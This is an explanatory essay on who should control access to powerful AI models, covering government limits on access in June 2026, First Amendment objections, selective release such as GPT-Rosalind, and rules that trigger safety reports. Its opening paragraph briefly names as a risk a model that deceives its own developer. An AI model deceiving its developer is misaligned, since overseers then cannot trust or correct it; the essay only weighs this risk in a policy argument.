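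Patel argues that if a model is too dangerous to release, it is also too dangerous to be used to build its successors. This is persuasive if the danger is that the model will deceive its developer, but less so if the danger is that strangers will misuse it, because a company can vet 200 researchers but not a million customers. Patel partly meets this objection by allowing the public version to have safeguards that the internal one lacks.

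### Governments choosing the customers

Like OpenAI, John Coleman of FIRE, a civil-liberties group, disliked the American government's limits on access to new models in June 2026. The National quotes him complaining that nobody knew what factors the government used to decide who could have access. He also argued that the First Amendment protects people who develop and use AI, including their right to share and receive information.

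Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who had supported the administration's lighter approach to AI, wrote that the restrictions on Anthropic significantly centralised control over advanced computing.

Supporters of government control reply that companies shouldn't make such decisions alone. Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хората?*, which retells an article from TIME, quotes Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for regulation, as saying that companies don't get to decide how much poison may go into his child's drinking water, because that is the government's job. The comparison works better for general limits than for lists of customers, because a water regulator sets a limit for everybody and doesn't choose which households may drink.

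None of the five sample rules requires the government to approve a customer. A duty to publish a report is the same whoever buys the model, so a legislature can adopt an early trigger and still reject the arrangements of June 2026. Part of FIRE's argument could still apply, because Coleman's list of First Amendment rights includes freedom from compelled speech, and a developer could argue that a compulsory safety report compels speech.

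The strength of that argument is unsettled. At a September panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said the danger closest to the core of the First Amendment is government control over what people can read. She rejected both the view that everything involving AI is speech and the view that none of it is.

### Access for a favoured few

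A rule that takes effect at public release requires nothing of a developer that sells only to 40 large organisations (Case A), but it requires a developer that lets anyone join (Case B) to publish its test results. The rule therefore slightly rewards exclusive access, and those 40 customers may gain a long lead over competitors who don't know what the model can do.

Leicht's *Locked Down* describes a wider version of this danger. He accepts that governments will tighten control over powerful AI and that the security risks are real, but he fears that limiting the best models to trusted partners will concentrate power. He wants security measures that also distribute some of that power.

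The case for selected access is that it gives careful users useful tools earlier. In April, OpenAI limited GPT-Rosalind, a biology model, to approved customers. A spokesperson told TIME that trusted access gets more capable systems to verified users sooner while managing the risk. The same knowledge can help a researcher study a virus or a terrorist make it deadlier, so opening the model to everyone at the same time isn't obviously fairer.

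A developer can limit a model like GPT-Rosalind to qualified laboratories and still publish its test results, with dangerous details removed. A rule with an early trigger for the report and a later one for general access would allow both. Smaller laboratories outside the programme would at least know what the model can do, and could ask why they had been left out.
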